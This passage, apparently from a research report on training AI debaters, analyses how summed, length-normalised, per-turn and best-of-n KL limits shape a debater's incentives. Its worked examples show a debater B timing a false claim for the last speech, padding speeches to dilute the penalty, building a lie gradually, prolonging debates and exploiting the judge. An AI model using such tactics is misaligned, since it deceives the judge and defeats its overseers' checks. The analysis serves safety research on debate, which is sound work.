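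Averaging makes a large difference to concentrated departures. Suppose a single token decides whether B concedes, and every other token in the speech keeps its old probability. With an upper limit of 1.2, the deciding token's probability can grow by these factors before clipping stops the update:

| Clipping rule | 100-token speech | 400-token speech |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 1.2 | 1.2 |
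| Arithmetic mean over the speech | 21 | 81 |
| Geometric mean over the speech | 83 million | No practical limit |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a factor of 21 restrains the debater only if the token started below 5%. Clipping by speech therefore does little to slow a sudden change at one decisive point, whether an honest concession or a false claim, and does less as speeches get longer.

Experiments outside debate suggest that the unit of clipping matters less than this arithmetic might imply. Chen and colleagues trained agents to answer questions with a search tool, using either GSPO or GRPO, which clips each token. On questions that need several searches, the two methods' average accuracies were within about half a percentage point of each other for all three models tested. GSPO's accuracy was higher for one model and lower for the other two.

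Their own method, adaptive clipping, helped more. It allows larger updates for turns that raise the model's probability of the correct answer more than other attempts do at the same stage. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 48.1%. The method needs a known correct answer, which a debate about an unsettled question lacks. Its loss also has no KL term for the reference model, so adaptive clipping changes only the update.

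A change to the update can still shift the balance between the reward and the penalty. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training* makes the credit for each turn proportional to the reward signal divided by the turn's length. If a developer combined this rule with a KL penalty in the loss that wasn't divided by length, the reward would count for a quarter as much in a 400-token speech as in a 100-token one. This would have the same effect as quadrupling β for the longer speech.

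*Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* uses a loss that combines turn-level ratios with an averaged KL penalty instead of a summed one. The penalty is β times the average KL divergence over all the tokens in a batch. If every debate doubled in length with the same divergence per token, this penalty would stay the same, while a summed one would double. Some of the procedures the paper considers are debates with a judge, but the reward is for a correct final answer, so no debater gains by defeating another.

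## Averaging the penalty over length

A developer can stop the penalty from growing with a debate by dividing it by the number of tokens. If a debater writes L tokens, its length-normalised penalty is

c · (1/L) · Σₜ KLₜ,

where the coefficient c multiplies the average KL divergence per token. Each nat therefore lowers the reward by c/L, wherever in the transcript it occurs. At 400 tokens, c = 20 gives 0.05 per nat, the same as β in the earlier examples. At 1,600 tokens it gives 0.0125. If every debate had the same length, the choice between sum and average would only change the units of the coefficient.

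*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) derives the same contrast between spread and concentrated departures for reasoning models under a summed penalty. As the text grows, an averaged penalty stays constant for a spread departure and shrinks for a concentrated one.

### The case for averaging

With the averaged penalty, the emphatic style lowers the reward by 0.40 at any length, whereas the summed penalty lowers it by 1.60 over 1,600 tokens. The averaged penalty is also independent of length for harmless changes, such as a habit of quoting evidence before interpreting it. If that habit also adds 0.02 nats per token, the summed penalty is 0.30 for a 300-token rebuttal and 0.10 for a 100-token one. Honest debaters sometimes need the longer rebuttal, as in the iceberg debate, where 250 characters were too few to explain a double meaning.

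A developer could also tune c on four-speech debates and keep the same value for sixteen-speech debates. Under the averaged penalty, a gain of 1 in win reward can offset an average of 0.05 nats per token at either length. Under the summed penalty, the same gain can offset only a quarter as much per token in the longer debate as in the shorter one.

Averaging the penalty most benefits careful play over many steps. In the prime-counting debate, Alice's 10.5 nats lower her reward by 0.53 under the summed penalty. If her hundred speeches have 100 tokens each, the averaged penalty lowers it by only 0.021. Even if the reference model gets each count right only 80% of the time, the averaged penalty is 0.045, whereas the summed penalty would exceed the value of the verdict.

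### The effect on a false claim

B's false claim about the timetable adds 4.6 nats, whatever the length of the debate. With c = 20, the penalty for the claim is 0.23 in a 400-token debate and 0.058 in a 1,600-token debate. If the claim raises B's chance of winning by 0.2, the best policy makes it in 36% of the shorter debates and practically all of the longer ones, where the odds of making it are e¹⁶ (about 8.9 million) times the odds under the reference policy. A claim that raised B's chance of winning by only 0.057 would appear in about 3% of the shorter debates and half of the longer ones.

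Averaging over longer speeches also reduces the penalty for defending a lie. In the earlier example, B has to defend a false opening claim three times. If the speeches become four times as long but the number of challenges stays the same, those defences lower the reward by 0.0375 instead of 0.15, and B opens with the claim 60% of the time instead of 0.4%.

Averaging reduces the penalty for concentrated honest departures by the same factor. If the reference model would concede a decisive objection 1% of the time, always conceding also adds 4.6 nats, which averaging reduces to 0.058. If both debaters write the same amount, averaging doesn't change whether lying or honest play incurs the larger penalty, because it divides both penalties by the same number. It makes both small compared with the verdict, so the incentives depend more on the judge's ability to reward honesty and less on what the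 reference model tends to write.

This is also the main objection to averaging. A debater can gain up to 1 in win reward, which would offset 20 nats of KL over 400 tokens but 80 nats over 1,600. The longer the debate, the less the penalty restrains a debater that has found a way to exploit the judge. A low average can also mislead the developer, as it would have in the longer chats of the teacher experiment by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues.

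### Padding

Under a length-normalised penalty, a debater can reduce the penalty for departing from its reference model by adding ordinary text. Suppose B makes its false claim in a 400-token transcript, then adds 400 tokens that its reference model would have written anyway. The 4.6 nats are now spread over 800 tokens, so the penalty drops from 0.23 to 0.115. B gains 0.115 even if the padding does nothing to persuade the judge.

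Padding lowers the average whenever it adds fewer nats per token than the transcript already has. B's 400-token transcript averages 0.0115 nats per token. If the reference model would have stopped 90% of the time, continuing adds 2.3 nats, so B has to write more than 200 further tokens before the average falls. A word limit on speeches may not leave room for that. Under a summed penalty, continuing would add 0.115 to B's penalty with no offsetting reduction.

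A separate penalty on length could cancel the incentive, but it would have to be large. At 400 tokens, each extra token of ordinary text lowers B's penalty by about 0.00058. A length penalty of that size per token would take 0.23 from every debater who writes 400 tokens, honest or not, and bring back the pressure against long rebuttals. One of the methods that Nohara and colleagues tested is gentler. It compares the length of each correct answer with the average for correct answers to the same problem, so hard problems can still have long solutions. A debate developer could compare the length of each speech with the average for speeches given at the same point in similar debates.

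The usual log-ratio estimate creates a separate incentive to write long speeches, even when there is no departure from the reference model to hide. The earlier reference model writes a 100-token speech 70% of the time and a 400-token speech 30% of the time, and both are equally likely to win. If the debater chooses the long speech more often, that speech gets a positive log-ratio, which the code divides by 400, while the short speech gets a negative one, which the code divides by only 100. The negative values therefore count for more, and the expected penalty becomes a bonus. With c = 20, the debater maximises its reward by writing the long speech 61% of the time, for a bonus of 0.024.

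*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which analyses summed and averaged penalties, warns that the sampled log-ratio and the exact divergence are no longer interchangeable when divided by a random length. Exact KL values at each position cannot be negative, so using them removes this bonus, but a model can still lower its average penalty by diluting a real departure over a longer transcript.

Padding benefits the debater only if the average penalty is part of the reward, because training then credits the decision to continue with the lower penalty that follows. *Distill Where the Student Goes* puts the average in the loss and deliberately leaves out the part of the gradient that would give this credit, because that part is noisy. A longer speech still weakens the pull towards the reference model at each position, provided the reward term is not also divided by length, but training gives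 the debater no incentive to write more for this effect.

### Four possible divisors

"Averaging over length" can mean dividing by the length of each speech, by the number of tokens the debater writes in a transcript, by the number of speeches, or by the number of tokens in a whole training batch. The choice of divisor affects which departures from the reference policy get a small penalty. In the table below, the coefficients are set so that every version gives a penalty of 0.05 per nat when a debater writes four speeches of 100 tokens. The table shows the penalties when the same debater writes 1,600 tokens, either in longer speeches or in more of them. The last row assumes that half the transcripts in the batch still have 400 tokens per debater, so the average is 1,000.

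| Divisor | False claim, 4 × 400 tokens | False claim, 16 × 100 tokens | Emphatic style, 4 × 400 tokens | Emphatic style, 16 × 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (summed penalty) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Length of each speech, then added up | 0.058 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Debater's tokens in the transcript | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Number of speeches | 0.23 | 0.058 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
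| Average tokens per debater in the batch | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Dividing by the length of each speech gives a debater a reason to put its false claim in its longest speech. The claim lowers the reward by 0.23 in a 100-token speech and by 0.077 in a 300-token one. Padding other speeches doesn't change this penalty. Dividing by the number of tokens in the transcript lets the debater reduce the penalty by padding any of its speeches, and the code must count only the debater's own tokens. If it also counted the opponent's, longer speeches by the opponent would reduce the debater's penalty for lying.

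The number of speeches is harder to manipulate, because the debate format usually sets it. The total number of tokens in a batch is harder still for any single debater to change much. In a batch of 1,000 transcripts with 400 tokens each, adding 400 tokens to one transcript increases the divisor by 0.1%. But if speeches get longer throughout training, the divisor grows too, and the penalty per nat falls even with the same coefficient.

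A developer can also divide the penalty by a constant for each debate format, such as its maximum length. This lets the developer use the same coefficient for short and long formats without rewarding padding, but a false claim still incurs a smaller penalty in the longer formats.

### Divisions inside the training loss

Some training code divides by length without the developer having chosen a length-normalised penalty. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in a group. For response i with Lᵢ tokens, the quantity to maximise is the group average of

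(1/Lᵢ) · Σₜ [reward termᵢₜ − β · KLᵢₜ].

The reward term comes from the response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response has the same advantage.

One nat of KL divergence offsets the same amount of reward in a long response as in a short one, because this formula averages both the reward term and the KL term over length. Going from 400 to 1,600 tokens divides both by four. GRPO's β therefore works like the coefficient of a summed penalty, apart from the flaws of penalties in the loss described earlier. Its units differ because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. For a verdict that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the same setting would correspond to 0.02 units of reward per nat.

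*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant that replaces Lᵢ with a constant and drops the division by the standard deviation. Its experiments had no KL penalty, so a developer who wants one has to add it. If the KL term goes inside the same brackets as the reward term, the constant divides both and the penalty stays a sum. If the developer keeps the old average for the KL term alone, the change to the reward term also makes the penalty length-normalised, at β · M/Lᵢ per nat, where M is the constant. With M = 1,600, that is 4β per nat in a 400-token speech and β in a 1,600-token one.

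A third rule adds up the terms for all tokens in a group or batch and divides by the total number of tokens. *SmartThinker* (2026) uses the same divisor for the KL term, so this rule too penalizes a nat of KL equally in every response. *ARLArena* (2026) lists four rules in use for training agents: an average within each response, an average over all tokens, a plain sum over each response, and a sum divided by a fixed maximum length. A published β is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the rule for each term.

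Papers often omit this detail. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined five open-source PPO implementations and found that all of them divided the loss by response length, although the standard formula does not. It suggests that the practice came from pretraining, where every text fills a context of fixed length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to check how their trainer's code does the averaging before relying on the mathematics.

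### How the division affects length

Dividing the loss by each response's length biases training towards short winning speeches and long losing ones, as described earlier for PPO. If a 1,600-token speech loses, training lowers the probability of each of its tokens about a quarter as strongly as it would for a 400-token speech that loses by the same amount.

Experiments on mathematics support this account. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, GRPO's responses kept growing, and Dr. GRPO's incorrect answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a similar pattern with a simpler fine-tuning method that spreads the advantage in the same way. A model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote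 longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones.

The bias could be modest in debate. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), positive and negative advantages roughly balance within each GRPO update, which limits the bias, though it is more pronounced in GSPO. The paper also predicts that responses lengthen when accuracy is low and shorten when it is high. Equally matched debaters each win half the time, which falls between those two cases.

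*DAPO* (2025) adopted the average over all tokens for a related reason. Very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, and averaging within each response penalised these too weakly, so response length and randomness both grew. *What Broke & Why* instead recommends averaging within each response if length creeps up while accuracy stays flat, and it attributes the weak penalty on long wrong answers to the average over all tokens. The formulas don't support this, because that average gives every token the same weight. *What Broke & Why* is correct, though, that averaging over all tokens gives long responses more influence on the update.

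### When one model plays both sides

That influence matters in debate because the same model often produces both debaters' speeches. Suppose A wins with 400 tokens and an advantage of 1, while B loses with 1,200 tokens and an advantage of −1. If the code averages over all tokens, A's speeches get 25% of the weight and B's get 75%. The update then puts three times as much weight on making B's text less likely as on making A's more likely. If B had won, the update would mostly make B's text more likely. The KL term is averaged the same way, so most of the pull towards the reference model also comes from tokens in the longer speaker's text.

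*DCPO* (2025) gives a similar example with two responses to one prompt, one with 500 tokens and an advantage of 1, the other with 1,500 tokens and an advantage of 0.5. The longer response contributes more to the loss (0.375 against 0.25) despite its smaller advantage. *EviRover* (2026) shows that this kind of averaging creates an imbalance whenever length correlates with advantage, and that a few very long transcripts can dominate an update.

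Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, compared the two averages by training two models on each of two sets of mathematics problems. Averaging over all tokens gave the higher peak accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but averaging within each response gave the higher final accuracy in three of the four. They explain that averaging over all tokens does better when response lengths vary widely and worse when successful and unsuccessful responses differ in average length.

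The paper's own rule averages over tokens separately for responses with positive and negative advantages, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each group. Training with this rule gave the highest final accuracy in three comparisons. For Qwen3-1.7B on one of the training sets, final accuracy was 47.0%, against 44.8% for averaging within responses and 43.6% for averaging over all tokens. In the example above, the rule would give A's win and B's loss equal weight, but among several winning speeches, the longest would still count most.

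### Evidence for averaging the penalty itself

The comparisons of loss rules do not test a length-normalised KL penalty, but *Distill Where the Student Goes* uses one for a model that answers questions in languages such as Thai and Korean from English documents. The penalty keeps the model close to a stronger teacher instead of to its own starting point. The paper argues that a summed penalty has an effective strength of β times the length, so averaging makes one β easier to reuse across datasets and models, which follows directly from the definitions.

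The paper's further argument, that a summed penalty can favour short outputs, is weaker, because the best policy under such a penalty is neutral about length, and a penalty in the loss, like the paper's own, gives no credit for stopping early. The paper also bounds how far the expected reward can move from the teacher's. For a reward between 0 and 1, the change is at most the square root of half the total KL divergence, and the total is at most the average per token times the maximum length. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, the bound reaches 1 when the maximum length is 100 tokens, so beyond that length it places no limit on a debater's win rate.

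The experiments compared training with and without the teacher penalty. The penalty prevented a drop in the share of answers in the correct language, which sometimes fell by up to about 27 percentage points without it. On questions originally written in several languages, one judge's average score rose from 70.6 to 71.8 with the penalty. These results support having a penalty, but the experiments did not test averaging it against summing it. The reward also included a small penalty on length to discourage runaway answers.

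Preference training offers a closer comparison. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, tested a version of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by its length. In the notation used earlier, the loss depends on

β · (r₀/L₀ − r₁/L₁).

If both responses have 100 tokens and β = 2, a difference of 1 in this quantity requires a gap of 50 nats between the log-ratios. At 400 tokens, the gap must be 200 nats. The researchers tried values of β from 1 to 3.5. For responses of about 120 tokens, that is roughly 0.008 to 0.029 per nat, compared with the 0.01 to 0.5 they tried for ordinary DPO.

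They trained a Phi-3 Medium model on preferences about safety and helpfulness and compared each method at its best settings. With length normalisation, responses were 15.9% shorter on average than with ordinary DPO and the summed KL divergence was 26.0% lower, while the mean score was nearly the same (up 0.3%). Dividing the average divergence by the average length suggests that divergence per token also fell by about 12%, so shorter responses do not explain the whole drop. But each method had its own best coefficient, so the result may partly reflect how strongly each one restrained the model. Among the best tenth of settings, ordinary DPO had the lower divergence because many of its runs had barely learned anything.

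Other results are mixed. An appendix to *SimPO* (2024) reports that length normalisation raised one benchmark score from 15.1 to 21.0 where the preference data strongly favoured long responses, but lowered it from 26.8 to 21.7 in another setting. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model using the method with β = 5, which amounts to 0.001 per nat in a 5,000-token solution. They argue that averaging keeps the preference signal from favouring either short or long responses. For the reinforcement learning that followed, they averaged the loss over all tokens in the batch and acknowledged that either way of averaging introduces some length bias.

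*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) keeps the log-ratios as sums and adds an explicit length term. Some models trained with this term and a small β wrote responses as short as those of models trained with β = 0.5, but had a significantly higher KL divergence. Overall, length and divergence were only weakly correlated, so shorter speeches are poor evidence that a debater has stayed close to its reference model. The length term also leaves some length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that in 11 of 12 settings with such a term, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the trained model's implied reward.

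*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a term that preserves the length-normalised probabilities of both responses in each pair, which improved benchmark scores. It also found that a small set of outlier tokens accounted for much of the change in the responses' likelihood. If debate training concentrates its changes in the same way, a long speech could have a low average divergence and still contain a few tokens that change what the debater claims.

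In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained agents that act over many turns and averaged a different term, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how random the model's choices are. They averaged it over the tokens in each turn, then over turns, then over transcripts. A KL penalty averaged this way would weight a nat in a 50-token speech twice as heavily as one in a 100-token speech. Adding their full method to PPO raised average success on a set of simulated science tasks from 38.4% to 96.8%, while adding it to GRPO raised success only from 81.6% to 83.8%. The method also limited swings in entropy over training, but the researchers did not test the averaging separately.

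They tested giving early turns a larger entropy weight than late ones, but the entropy of both stayed almost unchanged. They attribute this to the same model weights producing every turn. A debater also uses the same model weights in every speech, so dividing the penalty differently in early and late speeches may change the debater's behaviour in both.

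## A fixed allowance for each turn

Instead of penalising every nat, a developer can set a limit. Under a per-turn budget, each speech may diverge from the reference model by at most δ nats, and the debater cannot carry unused nats over to a later speech. With h for the transcript so far, the rule is

KL(π(· | h) ‖ ρ(· | h)) ≤ δ

at every point where the debater is about to speak. Departures within the limit incur no penalty.

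Under a limit of eight nats for a whole four-speech debate, B could save enough of its allowance to always make its false timetable claim in the last speech, which takes 4.6 nats. A budget of two nats per speech also adds up to eight, but B can use only two of them in the last speech. If the reference model would make the claim 1% of the time, B can make it with probability q only if

q · ln(q/0.01) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/0.99] ≤ δ.

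With δ = 2 nats, B can still make the claim about 58% of the time, and with δ = 0.5 nats, about 22%. If δ is 4.61 nats or more, B can make the claim every time.

The same limits apply to an honest concession that the reference model would make 1% of the time. Honest play that needs only a small change in every speech is much less constrained. In the prime-counting debate, Alice needs only 0.105 nats per speech to get every count right, so neither budget restrains her. A per-turn budget therefore favours many small departures over one large one, while a summed penalty does the opposite.

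B can partly get around the limit by trying again. If the claim would be equally useful in any of four speeches, B can make it at least once in 97% of debates with δ = 2 and in 63% with δ = 0.5. B can also build up to the claim gradually. Suppose the reference model has a 20% chance of mentioning a new timetable in one speech, then a 20% chance of adding that it affects weekends in the next, and then a 25% chance of saying that Saturday trains run. The combined chance is the same 1%, but each step takes at most about 1.6 nats, so with an allowance of two nats per speech, B can complete the lie by its third speech in every debate.

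### A multiplier for each turn

To enforce a limit, training can convert it back into a penalty per nat, called a Lagrange multiplier, and choose the value at which the debater uses exactly its allowance. Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, do this for single responses, with a separate multiplier for every prompt. If each point in a debate counts as a prompt, their solution becomes

π*(y | h) ∝ ρ(y | h) · exp[V(h, y)/λ_h],

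where V(h, y) is the expected win reward after speech y and λ_h is the value of λ that minimises

λ · (δ + ln Σ ρ(y | h) · exp[V(h, y)/λ]).

The policy has the same form as under a summed penalty, with λ_h in place of β. Unlike β, which is fixed throughout training, λ_h rises and falls with the stakes of each speech. The table shows how often B makes its claim in an unanswered last speech.

| Win reward gained by the claim | Summed penalty, β = 0.05 | Budget of 2 nats | Multiplier that enforces the budget |
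|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.5% | 58% | 0.004 |
| 0.20 | 36% | 58% | 0.041 |
| 0.40 | 97% | 58% | 0.081 |

The budget restrains B more than the summed penalty does when a lie would gain a lot, and much less when a lie would gain little. A debater trained under a budget alone has no reason to leave any of it unused, so it will adopt even a barely useful trick.

The budget also removes the penalty for defending an earlier lie if each defence fits within the limit. In the earlier example of a false opening with three defences of one nat each, a budget of two nats per speech leads B to open with the lie 58% of the time instead of 0.4%. With a budget of half a nat, B can defend the claim only 85% of the time at each challenge, and all three defences succeed in 62% of debates. Since a concession loses 0.5 and a successful defence gains only 0.1, B's best strategy is never to make the claim. A tight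 budget can therefore deter a lie that needs repeated defence, but it also restricts an honest debater's rarest rebuttals.

In practice, developers have to estimate the multiplier from samples, and Lee and colleagues do this with the rewards of N responses to the same prompt. Putting all the probability on the best of N equally weighted samples uses only ln N nats, so a budget of two nats never constrains the estimate when there are seven samples or fewer. A debate developer would need at least eight alternative speeches at every turn for that budget to have any effect, and many more to have a good chance of seeing a claim that the reference model makes 1% of the time.

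For single tokens, the calculation can be nearly exact, because the model provides the probability of every possible next token. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) limits the divergence at each token and changes the probabilities only at the few tokens that exceed the limit. On mathematics problems, this raised success rates by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points over clipping. However, a limit per token is a poor substitute for one per speech, because a 400-token speech would get four times the allowance of a 100-token one.

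The closest experiment to a per-turn budget trained teams of models that take turns writing to a shared transcript. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) updated one team member at a time and adjusted β, or stopped the update early, to keep that member's average divergence per message below 0.01 nats. With this limit, three 8-billion-parameter models scored 88.1% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics olympiad qualifier, compared with 84.9% with an adaptive penalty alone, 80.7% with a fixed penalty and 68.3% with no restraint.

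The team members were cooperating, so the result is weak evidence about honesty between opponents. The limit also applied to an average over messages, so a debater could put eight nats into one speech and none into three others. Xie and colleagues measured the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(old‖new), under which a limit of two nats would let B make its false claim 87% of the time.

All three methods, like clipping, measure divergence from a recent version of the model instead of the original. Lee and colleagues show that adding a penalty for leaving the original model gives a policy between the original and the one produced by their limit alone. A debate developer could similarly combine a limit and a penalty, using a budget to limit large departures and a small β to discourage pointless ones.

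### Steering β towards a target

An adaptive controller also changes β during training, but it aims at a typical total instead of limiting each speech. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, introduced one because runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. After each batch, their controller computes the relative error

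e = (KL − target) / target,

limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 · e. One update can therefore change β by at most 2%, and doubling it takes at least 35 updates. In one experiment, the target was 8 nats for a continuation of 24 tokens. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still describes steering towards a target KL as the standard design for a penalty in the reward.

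In debate training, such a controller would apply one β to every speech, so it would not stop a debater from saving its departure for the end. It would also make the penalty on one departure depend on unrelated ones. If debates became longer and an emphatic style pushed the total above the target, β would rise for every kind of departure. A rise from 0.05 to 0.1 would cut the frequency of a rare concession worth 0.2 in win reward from 36% to 7% of the relevant debates. If the total was below the target, β would fall until the debater departed further, even if the only way to gain more reward was to exploit the judge, whereas a budget would not push the debater to use the rest of its allowance.

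A KL target also does not guarantee a maximum. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, a 2024 paper on controlling the style of generated text, used adaptive control but still had to discard runs that ended above 20 nats, a level the researchers associated with repetitive reward hacking. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run in which the reward began to fall midway through training. The model had moved far from its starting point, and the KL term came to dominate the reward.

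The choice of target matters too. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses a more elaborate controller to keep the divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20. At the midpoint of 0.15, the total divergence would be 60 nats over 400 tokens and 240 over 1,600, so in debate this target would have the same drawback as a length-normalised penalty.

### Buying allowance with extra turns

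Under a per-turn budget, the total allowance grows with the number of speeches. Two nats per speech come to 8 nats over four speeches and 32 over sixteen. With only half a nat per speech, B could make its false claim at least once in 63% of four-speech debates and 98% of sixteen-speech debates.

If the format fixes the number of speeches, a debater cannot gain more allowance by prolonging the debate. If debaters can ask for another round, the one that benefits more from extra departures from the reference model has a reason to keep going. The request counts as a departure too, but a small one when the reference model would often continue anyway. Even if the reference model would end the debate 90% of the time, B could prolong it 95% of the time within an allowance of two nats. That would use up the allowance for the current speech, but the next speech would bring another two nats. Padding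 a speech helps under a length-normalised penalty but not here, because a 400-token speech has the same allowance as a 100-token one.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, address the same weakness at the level of tokens. They point out that a uniform limit lets a model use its full allowance at every step, so the text as a whole drifts a long way. Their method adds a running budget that tightens the limit for the next token once the average divergence so far exceeds a threshold. On competition mathematics, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% with this method and 49.2% with the uniform limit alone. Three smaller models gained between 1.9 and 3.7 percentage points.

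The running budget is an average, so the total allowance still grows with the length of the debate. A fixed total would remove the reward for prolonging a debate. For example, each speech could be allowed two nats, with no more than eight for the whole debate. But Alice needs 10.5 nats to count correctly through a hundred speeches, so she would have to accept some errors under this limit.

Mao and colleagues also make their limit stricter for early tokens and looser for late ones, reasoning that an early change affects more of the text that follows. Assigning the same limits to random positions worked less well. A debate developer should hesitate to copy this schedule, because it would give the largest allowance to the last speech, when the opponent can no longer reply to a lie.

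### Best-of-n selection as a budget

Best-of-n selection has a per-turn budget built in. The reference model writes n versions of a speech, a scorer such as the judge rates them, and the debater delivers the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the resulting KL divergence is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

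For n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats, whether the speech has 100 tokens or 400. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. For long texts the formula is usually close. If the reference model gives no single speech a probability above one in a million, the true value for n = 16 is within 0.0005 nats of the bound.

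Beirami and colleagues also consider selection block by block, where the model picks the best of n continuations, adds it to the text and repeats. The bound then grows in proportion to the number of blocks. If each speech is one block and n = 16, four speeches allow at most 7.3 nats and sixteen speeches allow at most 29.4. A debater who can add turns can therefore raise the limit under best-of-n, as under any other per-turn budget.

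Best-of-n is much stricter about rare claims, however. Selection can multiply the probability of a speech by at most n. If the judge always prefers speeches that contain B's false claim, the chance that at least one of 16 samples contains it is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%. An explicit budget of 1.84 nats would allow the claim more than half the time. This is because most of best-of-n's divergence comes from choosing between wordings that the judge likes slightly more or less. The choice of claim accounts for only 0.27 of the 1.84 nats.

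A policy optimised under a KL penalty can use its divergence more efficiently than best-of-n. Mroueh's comparison implies that the best such policy earns at least as much expected reward as best-of-n whenever it diverges at least as far from the reference model. In the small examples that Beirami and colleagues plot, though, the two have very similar win rates against the reference model at a given divergence.

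### Debates optimised by selection

For its selection experiments, Arcadia Alignment had a model write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of every solution and, in the longest format, 20 rebuttals to every critique. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest format took about 52,500 calls per question and cost roughly $500 per question. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, output "yes" or "no" for whether the solution was correct, and the proposer's score was the probability the judge assigned to "yes".

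The researchers then calculated what selection would do, without sampling again. Among N speeches ranked from worst to best, best-of-n picks the one with rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top speech has an 18% chance of being selected instead of 2%. The ranking is reversed for the critic, because the critic's goal is for the judge to reject the solution. Each solution's value is its average score against the critiques that selection favours, and the proposer's selection uses those values. The Beirami bound limits KL divergence to 1.40 nats per speech when n = 10, so a proposer that writes a solution and a rebuttal has at most 2.8 nats.

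The programming problems came from LiveCodeBench, the visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and the proofs from miniF2F. For the main tests, the researchers chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in more than 5% and at most 60% of attempts. Adding a critique or rebuttal often made the selected solutions more accurate, but choosing stronger critiques and rebuttals added almost no further accuracy. An ordinary critique from a prompted model did about as well as the best of ten. The pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly chosen questions.

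The results varied between questions. Selecting critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, where stronger critics worked out a numerical counterexample. For one wrong solution, the judge gave a score of 0.59 after a critique that failed to find a counterexample, and zero after one that found it. On another problem, even the best critic found no counterexample, and selection made the result worse. The sample was too small to say whether critic selection helps overall. A follow-up analysis suggested that extra critiques help mainly by making the average score less noisy. Picking the harshest critique made little difference, except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

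These results are limited evidence about training. If the reference model would include a certain lie in 1% of its solutions, 61% of the pools would not contain it, and best-of-10 could raise its frequency only to about 10%. Training could raise it much more, and because training changes the model's weights, a trick learned on one question could spread to others. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that training may favour tricks that work on the judge everywhere. Its case for using best-of-n as a proxy rests partly on earlier work by Gao and colleagues, in which accuracy followed a similar curve as win rate rose under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning went further along that curve. It is less clear that the two methods correspond when there are two players. Critic selection may have had a small effect only because the proposer had not yet been optimised hard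 enough for a better critic to matter.

The instructions also forbade critics and proposers from conceding, so the experiment cannot show how selection affects honest concessions. It does not compare ways of regularising a debater either, because every selected speech had a best-of-n limit and none had a penalty per nat.

### The schemes side by side

The table uses the false claim (4.6 nats) and the emphatic style (0.02 nats per token) from the earlier examples. The summed penalties use β = 0.05. The length-normalised penalty uses c = 20 and divides by all the tokens the debater writes.

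| Scheme | False claim (concentrated) | Emphatic style (spread) | Longer speech | Extra turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed over tokens | 0.23 at any length | 0.10 per 100 tokens | Free if the reference model would write it, otherwise 0.05 per added nat | Same as a longer speech |
| Speech-level, not divided by length | 0.23 at any length | 0.10 per 100 tokens | Same as summed over tokens | Same as summed over tokens |
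| Length-normalised | 0.23 over 400 tokens, 0.058 over 1,600 | 0.40 at any length | Ordinary text lowers the penalty for other departures | Same as a longer speech |
| Per-turn budget of 2 nats | No penalty, but at most 58% of the time in any one speech | No penalty up to 100 tokens per speech, after which the style must weaken | No added allowance | Adds 2 nats of allowance |
| Best-of-16 for each speech | No penalty, but at most 15% of the time in any one speech | No penalty, but at most 1.84 nats per speech | No added allowance | Adds up to 1.84 nats of allowance |

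## Length in debates that have been trained

Nobody appears to have trained debaters under two of these schemes and compared the results, but a few training runs give evidence about length. In the most detailed one, a word limit kept speeches short.

### A critic with a word limit

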